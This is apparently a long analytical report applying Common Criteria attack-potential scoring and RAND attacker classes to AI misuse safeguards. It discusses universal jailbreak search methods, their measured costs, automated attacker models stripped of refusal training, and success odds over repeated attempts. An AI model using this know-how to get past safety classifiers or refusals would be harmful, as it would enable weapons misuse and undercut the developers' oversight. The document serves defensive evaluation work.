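An evaluator can score only the attacks that somebody has found or imagined. Patel sorts the failures of Common Criteria evaluations into nine classes, one of which is that buyers misunderstand what vulnerability analysis involves. In the American style of evaluation, which checks every product in a category against the same requirements, the laboratory searches public sources for known weaknesses and tests whether they apply, while a buyer may picture skilled attackers spending weeks on the product. The analysis assumes an attacker with basic attack potential, who has limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge, but the products that seek certification often attract much more capable attackers.

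Claiming a higher level doesn't remove the problem. ROCA, a flaw made public in 2017, affected how certain chips generated keys for RSA, a widely used encryption method. It lets an attacker calculate some private keys from the matching public keys, which owners share freely. Patel points out that researchers found the flaw in chips with high-level certificates, which had been evaluated as resistant to attackers with high potential. The evaluators didn't know about the mathematics behind the attack.

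Under the 2022 methodology, vulnerability analysis also excludes weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, though other parts of the evaluation check whether the product implements the algorithms correctly. It's debatable whether this exclusion covers ROCA, because RSA itself was sound and the fault was in how the chips chose their prime numbers. Either way, a buyer who saw only the certificate would not have known about the exclusion.

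Evaluators can also miss simple attacks. In another of Patel's examples, researchers made a small hole in the casing of a certified PIN-entry device and tapped its internal wiring with a paperclip. No one at the laboratory had thought of this attack, which would presumably have scored very low.

Patel traces these failures to a mismatch between open-ended discovery and bounded evaluation. Nobody can write instructions for finding an unknown flaw the way they can for testing a login screen, so the result depends on the evaluator's skill and curiosity and on the time left in the schedule. For a new smart-card chip, ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing at the highest level, while attackers can keep trying for as long as the chip is in use. Laboratories also face commercial pressure, because the vendor chooses the laboratory and a more thorough search is more likely to find something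 that delays the certificate.

These cases show that serious flaws can survive a high-level evaluation, but not how often they do. Patel makes no claims about frequency and describes vulnerability analysis as the part of the taxonomy furthest from the author's own laboratory work. A list of failures also can't show how many flaws evaluators found and vendors fixed before the products went on sale.

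### Certificates age

A certificate applies to a product as it was on the day of the evaluation. Attacks get easier after that, as people publish papers and turn them into tools, and as equipment gets cheaper. According to the Common Criteria methodology, freely distributed tools can let people with little expertise carry out attacks that once required a lot of it.

Under the smart-card points, this could matter within a few years. Suppose an expert needs more than a month to identify an attack on a new chip, and the attack scores 31, just enough for the highest grade. Five years later, a proficient person with a published method can identify it in less than a week. The identification points for time and expertise each fall from 5 to 2. The new total is 25, so the unchanged chip now resists only moderate attackers, but its certificate still shows the old grade.

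New attack techniques lose points over time by design. Evaluators at first count the inventor's time and expertise, but they stop giving points for developing a technique once the certification bodies consider it mature. An identical chip submitted later may therefore fail even though the first one passed.

Patel notes that the certificate names an exact version, so when an urgent security update comes out, an operator must either install it and run an uncertified version or keep the certified version with its known flaw. Certification schemes can extend a certificate to minor updates, but they work more slowly than attackers do. The certificate can also stop applying without warning when settings change, for example if an administrator switches on an outdated encryption option for one old machine and never switches it off.

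Ageing is easier to manage for cards than for most software because cards expire, and an attack that takes longer than the card's life is useless. ENISA puts the normal replacement cycle at roughly three to five years, and issuers may change shared keys on a similar schedule.

### The case for scoring anyway

Even so, the scores aren't arbitrary. Two laboratories that both call an attack "difficult" may mean different things, but if one gives it 18 points and the other 24, they can compare their values for each factor and find where they disagree. Evaluators have to explain each value in their report, and the developer can challenge it. If the evaluators and the developer can't agree, the certification body decides. ENISA also publishes a catalogue of attack types that smart-card evaluators have to consider, so a laboratory can't pass a product because it overlooked a listed type, such as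 laser attacks. These rules make agreement more likely, but measuring how closely laboratories agree would take a trial in which several of them scored the same attack.

The guidance also changes as attacks improve. CCDB's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2013), an earlier edition from the committee that oversees the Common Criteria, lists revisions going back to 2002. Government agencies from five countries worked on that edition with card manufacturers and laboratories. ENISA expects further revisions because computing power is growing and tools are becoming cheaper and easier to get.

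Most of the points for time, expertise and knowledge are the same in the 2013 and 2025 editions, but the explanations of the categories changed more. The 2013 edition defined an expert as someone familiar with the developer's knowledge and with techniques for defining new attacks. Under a more practical test added in 2025, an expert can invent an attack or adapt a complicated one to a new target, while a proficient person can follow an existing procedure and adjust the settings as the manual describes. Evaluators are more likely to agree on whether someone followed a procedure than on how "familiar" that person was with the subject.

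Regulators also need this kind of detail. *Cyber Security (CYBER); Methods and Protocols for Security* (2025), a specification from the European standards body ETSI, gives the definitions of two assurance levels in EU law. "Substantial" assurance concerns attackers with limited skills and resources, and "high" assurance concerns those with significant ones. Like the IEC levels, these definitions describe a kind of attacker but don't specify how to test a product against one. ETSI pairs the AVA_VAN levels with its own method of threat analysis, which gives evaluators something to measure. Without such a scale, each laboratory would have to set its own boundary between "limited" and "significant".

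## Attacker classes that AI developers already use

RAND, an American nonprofit research organization, has sorted the attackers that AI companies face into classes. It gives figures for their staff, time and money, which the EU's definitions lack. AI developers also name classes of actor in their own safety rules, mostly to describe whom a dangerous model would help.

### RAND's five categories of attack

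In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) examined what it would take to stop someone from stealing the weights of an advanced model. The report sorts attacks into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reproduce the definitions in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report:

| Category | People | Time | Budget | Head start |
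|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
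| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

Each security level is based on one of the categories. A system at RAND SL1 can probably stop an OC1 attack, and so on up to RAND SL5, which is meant to withstand the few highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

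To assign defenses to levels, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to get the weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover. The experts rated how feasible each one was for each category of attacker. If an attack was infeasible for OC2 but feasible for OC3, the defense against it generally went into RAND SL3. A reader can therefore trace most measures back to a category of attacker, which is hard with IEC SL 4, where the login requirement is the same as at IEC SL 3. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about the two state-level categories, so the judgments behind the upper levels are less reliable.

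RAND cites IEC 62443 as a framework that favors concreteness over flexibility, and says its own levels are closer to that approach. Both scales also have trouble placing attackers who are strong in one respect and weak in another. Each of RAND's categories includes everything the one below can do, so an amateur with a million dollars has no obvious place. Insiders also fit badly, because a disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a criminal syndicate but already has inside access. RAND puts both in OC3 because defending against them takes a similar investment, even though some of the measures differ.

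RAND is more careful about labels than people who write about IEC 62443. It treats each category's title as only an example, and the definition takes precedence. A government that spends $5,000 on a quick attempt is therefore running something like an OC2 operation.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models above two of its danger thresholds. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have extended RAND's scheme from model weights to the research ideas behind them. They keep the five attacker classes but need new defenses, because an idea can leak in a conversation at a conference. A company might reasonably aim for the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its ideas.

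That extension is a modest precedent for applying the same attacker classes to AI safeguards. One difficulty is that attackers may be unable to use what they obtain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training method is of little use to a thief without the computing power and engineers to apply it, though the thief could sell it to someone who has both. Similarly, someone who obtains biological instructions may be unable to use them.

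### Theft is a different problem from misuse

RAND limits its report to theft, copying and mimicry of model weights and excludes misuse through a model's ordinary interface, so its security levels don't measure how well a model refuses dangerous requests. A company could meet RAND SL5 and still run a chatbot that anyone can easily jailbreak.

RAND SL3 includes blocking suspicious queries and limiting how many times one account can query the model. These defenses resemble misuse safeguards, but they are meant to protect the weights, which an attacker can try to reconstruct or imitate by asking the model enough questions. RAND's list of attacks leaves out manipulative prompts unless they make the system run code.

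Comparing the cost of jailbreaks with the budgets on RAND's scale is of limited use. FAR.AI estimates that a universal jailbreak costs $58 for Grok 4.5, which is well within the OC1 budget, and at least $14,000 for Claude Fable 5, which exceeds the OC2 budget. But each RAND budget is for an operation with a particular level of skill and amount of time, while FAR.AI's estimates are for using a toolkit that its own experts had already built.

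RAND warns against relying too heavily on the estimated cost of an attack. If a way of breaking into a web browser costs $500,000 to develop, a state that already has one can reuse it for much less. The same is surely true of jailbreaks.

Theft matters to misuse in one respect: a thief, like anyone who downloads released weights, can run the model without its outer safeguards. RAND puts the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). A state program that can steal a model therefore does not need to jailbreak it, and stronger safeguards would do little to stop that program unless the weights were about as hard to get as the safeguards were to bypass.

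### Whom the thresholds name

Developers' frameworks revolve around capability thresholds, which are descriptions of what a model would have to be able to do before it needs stronger protection. For chemical and biological weapons, the description usually includes the person the model would help. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes the wording in the policies current in December 2025. The table takes OpenAI's version 2 and Google DeepMind's version 3.0 from there and Anthropic's from version 3.4:

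| Threshold | Actor named | Skill or resources assumed | What the model would enable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | "undergraduate STEM degrees", as an example; no budget | Making or obtaining, and deploying, a weapon with catastrophic potential |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | "a well-resourced team" | "millions of dollars" and recent PhDs from top programs, as an example | Doing without a world-leading specialist |
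| OpenAI, High | "'novice' actors" | "a basic relevant technical background"; no budget | Creating a known threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | "an expert", or nobody | None stated | Developing a highly dangerous novel threat, or the model completing the work itself |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | "low to medium resourced actors" | No skill level stated | Additional expected harm at severe scale |

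Google DeepMind describes actors only by their resources and OpenAI only by their skill, so a virologist with little money would be a low-resourced actor for Google DeepMind and an expert for OpenAI. Only Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons includes both, and it mentions money and PhDs only as an example in a footnote.

"Novice" also covers people with more training than the word suggests. OpenAI's novice has some relevant technical background, and Anthropic's example has a science or engineering degree. Someone who left school at sixteen with no training would need more help than either, so a model could cross these thresholds and still be of little use to them.

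Each threshold also needs a baseline. OpenAI measures the help a model gives against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons compares the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the year keeps the baseline from rising as widely available chatbots improve. As a result, a new model can cross a threshold even if it adds little to what an attacker could get from last year's models.

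None of the thresholds in the table mentions a state program. Before its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's policy (version 2.2) had a threshold for substantially helping "moderately resourced state programs" with expert teams. The current policy refers to a well-resourced team, which could belong to a government or a wealthy private group.

Other companies' policies show that the order of the classes is unsettled. Microsoft rates a model as medium risk if it gives an expert some help with a known weapon, high risk if it gives meaningful help to someone with a science education, and critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person. The risk rises as the actor's skill falls, presumably because low-skilled people far outnumber those with a doctorate in virology. IEC 62443 uses the opposite order, with the weakest attackers at the lowest level. A developer who copied the IEC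 order without thinking would give novices the lowest priority, although Microsoft rates a weapon that novices can build as a critical risk.

For novel weapons, unlike known ones, experts are the greater worry because nobody else could do the work. In Meta's policy, small groups with low or moderate skill might acquire known weapons, while a group "with extensive resources" might develop a new one faster.

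A model also meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if, once connected to the right equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. This second route doesn't depend on a human attacker's skill. Somebody would presumably still have to give the instruction, but an attacker class based on scientific training would be of little use for describing that person.

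### What the safeguards have to withstand

A developer can name the person a model would help without saying how hard its safeguards must be to bypass. In its framework, OpenAI commits not to release a model that reaches High until it has "robust and effective safeguards" that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. But the passage doesn't specify which attacker the safeguards must stop, or how many hours bypassing them should take.

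METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies it compared and measures against misuse in all twelve. According to its summary, developers commit to securing their weights against "increasingly sophisticated adversaries", but for a deployed model they commit to measures that significantly reduce the risk of misuse. Only the commitment on weights is graded by attacker. The regulations METR quotes don't grade misuse safeguards by attacker either. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for risk tiers defined by what models can do, and California's SB 53 requires developers to set out thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

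Anthropic goes further than the others. Under its policy for non-novel weapons, a developer should argue strongly that individual users and relatively small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and should include a strong case that the safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". This identifies the attackers and hints at what counts as success, but it puts no number on "difficult". A jailbreak that works once in fifty tries, or that the developer fixes the next morning, probably wouldn't count as reliable, sustainable circumvention.

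For novel weapons, the recommendation assumes a stronger attacker, and a reliable jailbreak should be "unlikely" even for groups with plenty of money and staff. This is a clear exception to the pattern because it specifies whom the safeguard must resist. For theft, the same passage refers to RAND SL4, which corresponds to 100 people working for a year with up to $10 million. No comparable scale exists for jailbreaks, so the requirement is only that they be "unlikely".

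The top threshold concerns models that could automate the work of whole research teams. For these models, the recommended argument must cover any team of users, including teams backed by leading states, and malicious insiders up to the chief executive.

Anthropic presents these passages as recommendations for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following them unilaterally. It lists its own plans in a separate column. For non-novel weapons, it expects to meet the recommendation but doesn't guarantee it. For novel weapons, it promises protections at least as strong as those it already uses for non-novel weapons, applied to more kinds of request. A well-resourced team would therefore face safeguards on more subjects, but Anthropic doesn't promise that those safeguards would be harder to get past.

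Earlier versions were stricter on this point. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised to pause if it couldn't put the required measures in place. The new policy has a narrower promise that if Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors with a model above the top threshold, it will require a strong argument along the lines of its recommendations and delay as needed.

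Anthropic also uses two measures of strength that don't refer to an attacker or a number of hours. Its classifiers must be at least as robust as the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers, the system it introduced to block dangerous requests. Its plans for the most capable models also include making its own testers better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programs combined. Both measures can show improvement over time, but an outsider would need to know how good the first classifiers or the bounty hunters were to learn anything about a particular attacker.

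Anthropic moved its policy away from fixed lists because it found specifying controls in advance for future models too rigid. It now prefers to describe the argument a developer should make and "what sorts of actors it should address". This approach starts with the attacker but leaves each developer to decide what evidence is enough, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good assessment. An IEC 62443 certificate has the opposite problem, because it lists features in detail but provides little evidence about the attacker.

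### Attackers outside the scope

Some standards set an upper limit by excluding stronger attackers. ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in a database of AI policies, preserves a passage from an earlier version in which the required standards protect against misuse and theft by non-state adversaries. This wording is useful because it shows readers that the developer never designed the safeguard to stop a government, much as a Common Criteria level shows which attacks are too difficult to count in the evaluation.

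In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security half of those standards, which deals with theft. The policy had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic reasoned that a few employees capable of stealing the model would not change the risk much. The weapons threat that concerned it involved many users with access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft.

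Neither IEC 62443 nor the Common Criteria scores the number of attackers. RAND notes that its feasibility ratings apply to a single operation, and that the chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts. If a safeguard stops 98 percent of attackers and a hundred of them try independently, the chance that at least one gets through is about 87 percent (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A safeguard against novices may have to be more reliable than one against state programs because there are many more novices.

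Anthropic has applied one of its actor classes to a safeguard at least once, though only after the fact. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap disclosed in the company's August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers against biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate the model's answers. About 50,000 people had access, and outside vendors had vetted them. According to Anthropic, many of those vendors could not have screened out "even CB-1 threat actors", apparently its shorthand for the people in its non-novel weapons scenario. Vetting was one of the main barriers left, and naming a class of attacker let Anthropic say that it was too weak.

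### Describing the attacker in more than one dimension

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, treat the attacker as a separate part of the analysis. In their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, first published in 2025, they analyze each risk by deployment environment, threat source and the capability that enables the harm. Under this approach, the same capability can pose different risks depending on who can access it and where.

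The most detailed description of attackers comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second public draft of a set of voluntary guidelines known as AI 800-1, separates state actors from three illustrative non-state ones for chemical and biological misuse:

- an organized violent group with several members, some funding and possibly access to suitable facilities
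- an individual with advanced scientific expertise, such as a PhD in a relevant field
- a lone actor or small group with limited expertise and resources

The draft then suggests assessing each of them on scientific expertise and laboratory experience, available time, ability to get materials, and ability to use AI models, including getting past safeguards. The virologist who can't jailbreak a model would score high on expertise and low on AI use. A teenager who jailbreaks chatbots for fun would have the reverse profile, and the two working together would be more worrying than either alone.

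NIST also distinguishes unauthorized access, such as breaking in to steal the weights, from unauthorized use, such as jailbreaking a model that the user is allowed to access. RAND's levels deal mainly with unauthorized access. The actor profiles in the draft can apply to both.

For testing safeguards, NIST's draft guidance recommends comparing the testers' expertise, resources and time with those of a relevant threat actor. If the testers have less, the developer can compensate by giving them more access or an easier task. The developer should then record who the testers were, how long they had and what access they got. This is most of the information an evaluator would need to score an attack as the Common Criteria does. The draft sets no minimum, however, so a developer who records that a proficient tester bypassed a safeguard in an afternoon must still decide alone whether it resisted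 for long enough.

Even the comparison may be hard to make because, according to the draft, developers may be unable to imitate a malicious actor's time, equipment or rare expertise, and a fully realistic test could be dangerous or unethical. Governments know more about who is trying to build such weapons, and NIST suggests that they give developers suitable threat profiles. Some of that material would have to stay confidential. The draft says developers might publish broad categories of actor, but detailed threat profiles may be better kept to a small group.

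## Scoring the effort needed to get past an AI safeguard

An evaluator would have to decide what each of the five factors means for a chatbot before turning the records that NIST recommends into a Common Criteria score. Any such translation would be tentative, and some factors fit much better than others.

### What each factor would mean

Elapsed time would be the hours an attacker spends on attempts. The general table's shortest step is a day, so an attack that takes a few minutes scores zero points, the same as one that takes a full working day. Automation also makes time harder to interpret, because someone who runs ten copies of an attack program in parallel finishes in roughly a tenth of the time and spends about the same amount of money. For devices with security boxes, ENISA counts only a third of the time a machine runs unattended, but a laboratory has a limited number of payment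 terminals to test, while an attacker can open as many conversations with an AI system as the developer allows.

Expertise would be skill at getting models to answer requests they have been trained to refuse. ENISA's practical test carries over well, since an expert can invent a jailbreak and a proficient person can follow and adjust a published one. But a skilled jailbreaker may be unable to tell a correct laboratory protocol from one that is wrong but sounds plausible. According to OpenAI, the AISI team that tested its biological safeguards combined people who knew how to attack models with people who knew biosecurity. The Common Criteria assign 8 points instead of 6 when an attack needs experts in strictly different fields, so an evaluator would have to decide whether checking the model's answer counts as part of the attack.

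Knowledge of the product would cover what the attacker knows about the safeguards, such as what the classifiers look for and where the developer draws the line between permitted and forbidden questions. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, model variants with some guardrails removed, its internal policy on biological misuse and the reasoning of its monitoring models. An outsider has none of this. An evaluator would probably rate the policy and the monitors' reasoning as sensitive, worth 7 points, and could use ENISA's method of scoring the attack both with and without the material OpenAI provided. This factor fits chatbots less well than smart cards, because each refusal shows the attacker roughly where the line is, while a failed attack on a smart card may reveal very little.

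The window of opportunity would depend on how many queries and accounts an attacker can use before being banned. If an account counts as one copy of the product, an attack that takes less than a day and fewer than ten accounts has easy access, and one that uses up a hundred accounts has difficult access. Developers can narrow this window by checking identities and watching for suspicious behavior. Ten accounts that each need only an email address shouldn't score the same as ten that each need a passport. An attacker can also develop a jailbreak on a downloaded model, where nobody can ban them, and try it on the guarded model only at the end.

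Equipment would be computing power and helper models, which are AI models that write or test the attack prompts. A laptop, an ordinary subscription and a downloadable model would count as standard. A purpose-built attack toolkit might be specialized, and a model trained to attack one developer's safeguards would be bespoke. This is probably the weakest of the five translations, because a helper model supplies skill as well as speed. If anyone can download a model that is good at jailbreaking, its user gets zero points for both equipment and expertise.

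### Two invented attacks

Suppose that in attack A, someone familiar with jailbreaks spends an afternoon adapting a published one, using a laptop and a service that doesn't monitor its accounts. In attack B, an expert works for three weeks from public information and loses about thirty accounts. The last column shows the score for a stranger who copies attack B after the expert has posted it online.

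| Factor | Attack A | Attack B | B, copied after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day: 0 | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a day: 0 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the safeguards | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Moderate: 4 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 3 | 14 | 1 |
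| Attack potential required | Basic | Moderate | Basic |
| Levels the safeguard can still meet | None | AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.3 | None |

If attack A succeeds against a safeguard, the safeguard fails at every level. If the easiest successful attack is B, the safeguard could pass at AVA_VAN.3 but would fail at AVA_VAN.4. It could pass at AVA_VAN.3 partly because of the account bans. If the developer didn't monitor accounts, the expert would have unlimited access, B's total would fall to 10, and the safeguard could meet only AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2.

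Publication lowers the score from 14 to 1, although the developer has changed nothing, and the safeguard now fails at every level. With a smart card, the stranger would still need another card and some equipment, but here they need only an account and the ability to copy and paste.

Copying a jailbreak may be slightly harder than that. FAR.AI expects word-for-word copies of public jailbreaks to work less well, because developers patch the ones that circulate widely. The idea behind the jailbreak still works, but someone has to rework it. The copied attack scores 4 if that takes a proficient person and 7 if it takes an expert. Both scores are below 10, so the safeguard still fails. It passes only if a patch also stops reworked versions, which closes the window of opportunity.

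Some developers haven't made even the simple patch. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reports that a public jailbreak written for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked unchanged on the new model. Low-skill attackers got past the model's built-in safeguards 98 to 100 percent of the time in every domain tested. An evaluator would score that attack close to the last column of the table.

A developer would therefore need to publish separate scores of 14 for finding the attack and 1 for repeating it. Adding them together, as the smart-card rules do, would hide the score for repeating the attack, which matters most once the method is public.

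### What a universal jailbreak costs

The invented scores depend on guesses about effort. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measured some of that effort in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the full account of FAR.AI's July tests. They began with 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, which can combine in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500 by hand.

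Trying all 1,500 combinations on every dangerous request was impractical, so the team filtered them first. The requests covered five domains (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber). Within a domain, each combination had to work on at least half of eight requests, then on at least half of 24 new ones. The team tested those that passed both rounds on the domain's full set of 72. A combination counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75 percent) in at least one domain.

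| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert choices | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200, if one exists |

When an expert chose the combinations, the share that were universal rose from 6 percent to 77 percent on Grok 4.5 and from 2 percent to 46 percent on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two weaker models. The expertise factor is meant to capture this difference. The expert's choices mostly worked better in the same places where random ones already worked, so a low-effort random search may indicate where a skilled attacker would do well.

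Newer models don't always have stronger safeguards. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and Grok 4.5 had none, but random search found more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two models whose safeguards held, also had none for biology. Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of the best safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defenses.

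### How far to trust the dollar figures

The $58 is an average, which FAR.AI calculated by dividing what it spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies a total of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. A criminal doesn't need 63 jailbreaks, so Timm and colleagues also modeled an attacker who stops after finding one. That attacker's cost is roughly the price of an attempt multiplied by the number of candidates tried and the number of attempts on each.

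This attacker tests each candidate on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and tests the remaining candidates on 95 more. The total of 103 requests is enough to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85 percent of the time from one that works 75 percent of the time, with a 5 percent risk of accepting the worse one and a 20 percent risk of missing the better one. If one candidate in ten passes this first check, the attacker sends an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 prompts per candidate instead of 103. The model's cost estimate is higher if the working jailbreaks are near-copies of one another, because there are then fewer separate weaknesses to find.

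| Cost of finding one universal jailbreak | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| With the quick check | $102 to $206 | $307 to $581 |
| Without it | $719 to $954 | $1,900 to $6,200 |
| Biology | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 |

The first two rows cover the other four domains. The estimate for cyberattacks with Grok is $206 here and $24 in FAR.AI's summary, though both figures come from the same tests. An attacker who skipped the quick check would pay $954. The four models rank in the same order under every set of assumptions Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking is much more reliable than the prices.

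Raising the threshold for "universal" lowers the estimated cost, although a jailbreak that works on 90 percent of requests ought to be harder to find than one that works on 60 percent. This happens because the attacker in the model needs fewer prompts to confirm a jailbreak against a higher threshold. The dollar figures are calculated from a formula, not observed from actual purchases.

Unlike the $58, the $14,200 comes from a search that found nothing. When 1,000 combinations all fail, the true share that would work could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, with 95 percent confidence, so the formula calculates the cost as though the search had found about three. The result depends heavily on how much FAR.AI tested. It is the same for Claude Fable 5 on cyberattacks as for Grok 4.5 on biology, but this doesn't show that the two are equally hard to break.

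The counts of universal jailbreaks are probably too low. Automated judges decided whether each answer was harmful, and when the team compared their decisions with human labels on 600 responses, the judges had missed 24 percent of the real successes and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the failures. If those errors were spread evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98 percent of requests to be scored at 75 percent. The errors can't be spread quite that evenly, because 385 of the expert's combinations would then be unlikely to have passed, but the judges must have missed some universal jailbreaks.

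FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks, which change according to how the model responds. These cost more to run but work better against strong defenses. In February 2026 the UK AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore valuable evidence that they resisted attacks prepared in advance, but such attacks are only part of what an expert could try.

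Rohin Shah, Google DeepMind's director of AGI safety and alignment, said the results "should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security", because jailbreaks differ in severity. That is a fair objection, since FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct or gave an attacker any uplift, so severity needs its own scale. But differences in severity don't explain why the same attacks on the same requests produced 249 universal jailbreaks for Gemini and none for two of its rivals.

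On the Common Criteria scale, a proficient person who used the toolkit against Grok or Gemini for a day would score 3, or 7 if the toolkit counts as specialized equipment. Points for access could raise this score, because the cost formula includes the price of prompts but not the cost of banned accounts. Even against Grok, the attacker would need to send at least a couple of hundred plainly dangerous requests to find and confirm one universal jailbreak. A developer that closed accounts after every few such requests could move the attack into the moderate access category, which adds 4 points. The total would then be 11 if the toolkit counts as specialized, and the safeguard could meet AVA_VAN.2.

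Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would get no score from these tests, because FAR.AI's lower bound doesn't describe an actual attack.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AISI's measurements are closer to what the Common Criteria require, because they record how long skilled people took. For certain categories of malicious request, jailbreaking one leading system took ten minutes and jailbreaking another took seven hours, which AISI reports as a 40-fold difference.

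The general table would not reflect this progress. Ten minutes and seven hours both fit into a working day, so both earn zero points for time. Adding 6 points for an expert and 1 for easy access gives each attack a score of 7, so both systems fail at every level. A table for AI safeguards would need steps for minutes, hours and days below the first step of the existing one. The points for those steps would be as much a convention as the current ones.

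The existing table could still separate the two systems on other factors. If the seven-hour attack had used up ten or more accounts, access would be moderate and the score would be 10, enough for AVA_VAN.2. If it had also depended on sensitive information from the developer, the score would be 17, enough for AVA_VAN.3. If a report gives only the hours, the safeguard could therefore be anywhere from failing every level to passing AVA_VAN.3.

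Newer figures are even harder to convert into points. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based partly on attacks by its own automated red-teaming systems. To assign points, an evaluator needs to know how capable an attacker each model can resist, which this comparison doesn't show.

The security company Gray Swan measures the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 54 models for these tests, reports a chance of 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, it reports 5.7 percent on chemical weapons and 6.2 percent on biological weapons. Both models came out in November 2026.

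A small chance of success per attempt adds up over many attempts, just as it does over many attackers. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that at 1 percent per attempt, 90 independent attempts give about a 60 percent chance of at least one success. By the same arithmetic, the chemical figures imply that an attacker would have even odds of success after about 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and about 12 on Gemini 4 Neon.

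These numbers are rough because real attempts aren't independent, and some requests may never get through while others do so easily. A single break also falls well short of a universal jailbreak. Still, the numbers show why the window factor matters so much for AI. An attacker could make fifty attempts in an afternoon, and success may depend mainly on whether the developer closes the account after the fifth.

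### Whether expertise still describes a person

In the Common Criteria, skill belongs to people, and equipment helps them apply it. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested what happens when the attacker is an AI model. They removed the refusal training from 22 open models so the models would cooperate, then had them try to jailbreak 29 targets. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, with up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests.

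They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. An attacker's average success across all targets rose almost linearly with its score. Against a given target, success followed an S-shaped curve that depended on the capability gap between the two models. An attacker at least as capable as its target usually did well, but success fell quickly once the target was more capable. Scores in social-science subjects such as psychology predicted attack success better than scores in science and engineering, which suggests that attacking successfully depends heavily on persuasion.

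Panfilov and colleagues conclude that human attackers should succeed less often as models improve, because human ability changes little from year to year. They also conclude that existing systems face stronger attackers each time someone releases a better downloadable model. The forecast for human attackers assumes a score of 0.898 on the exam, which is a crude measure of a person whose main strength may be patience or an unusual imagination.

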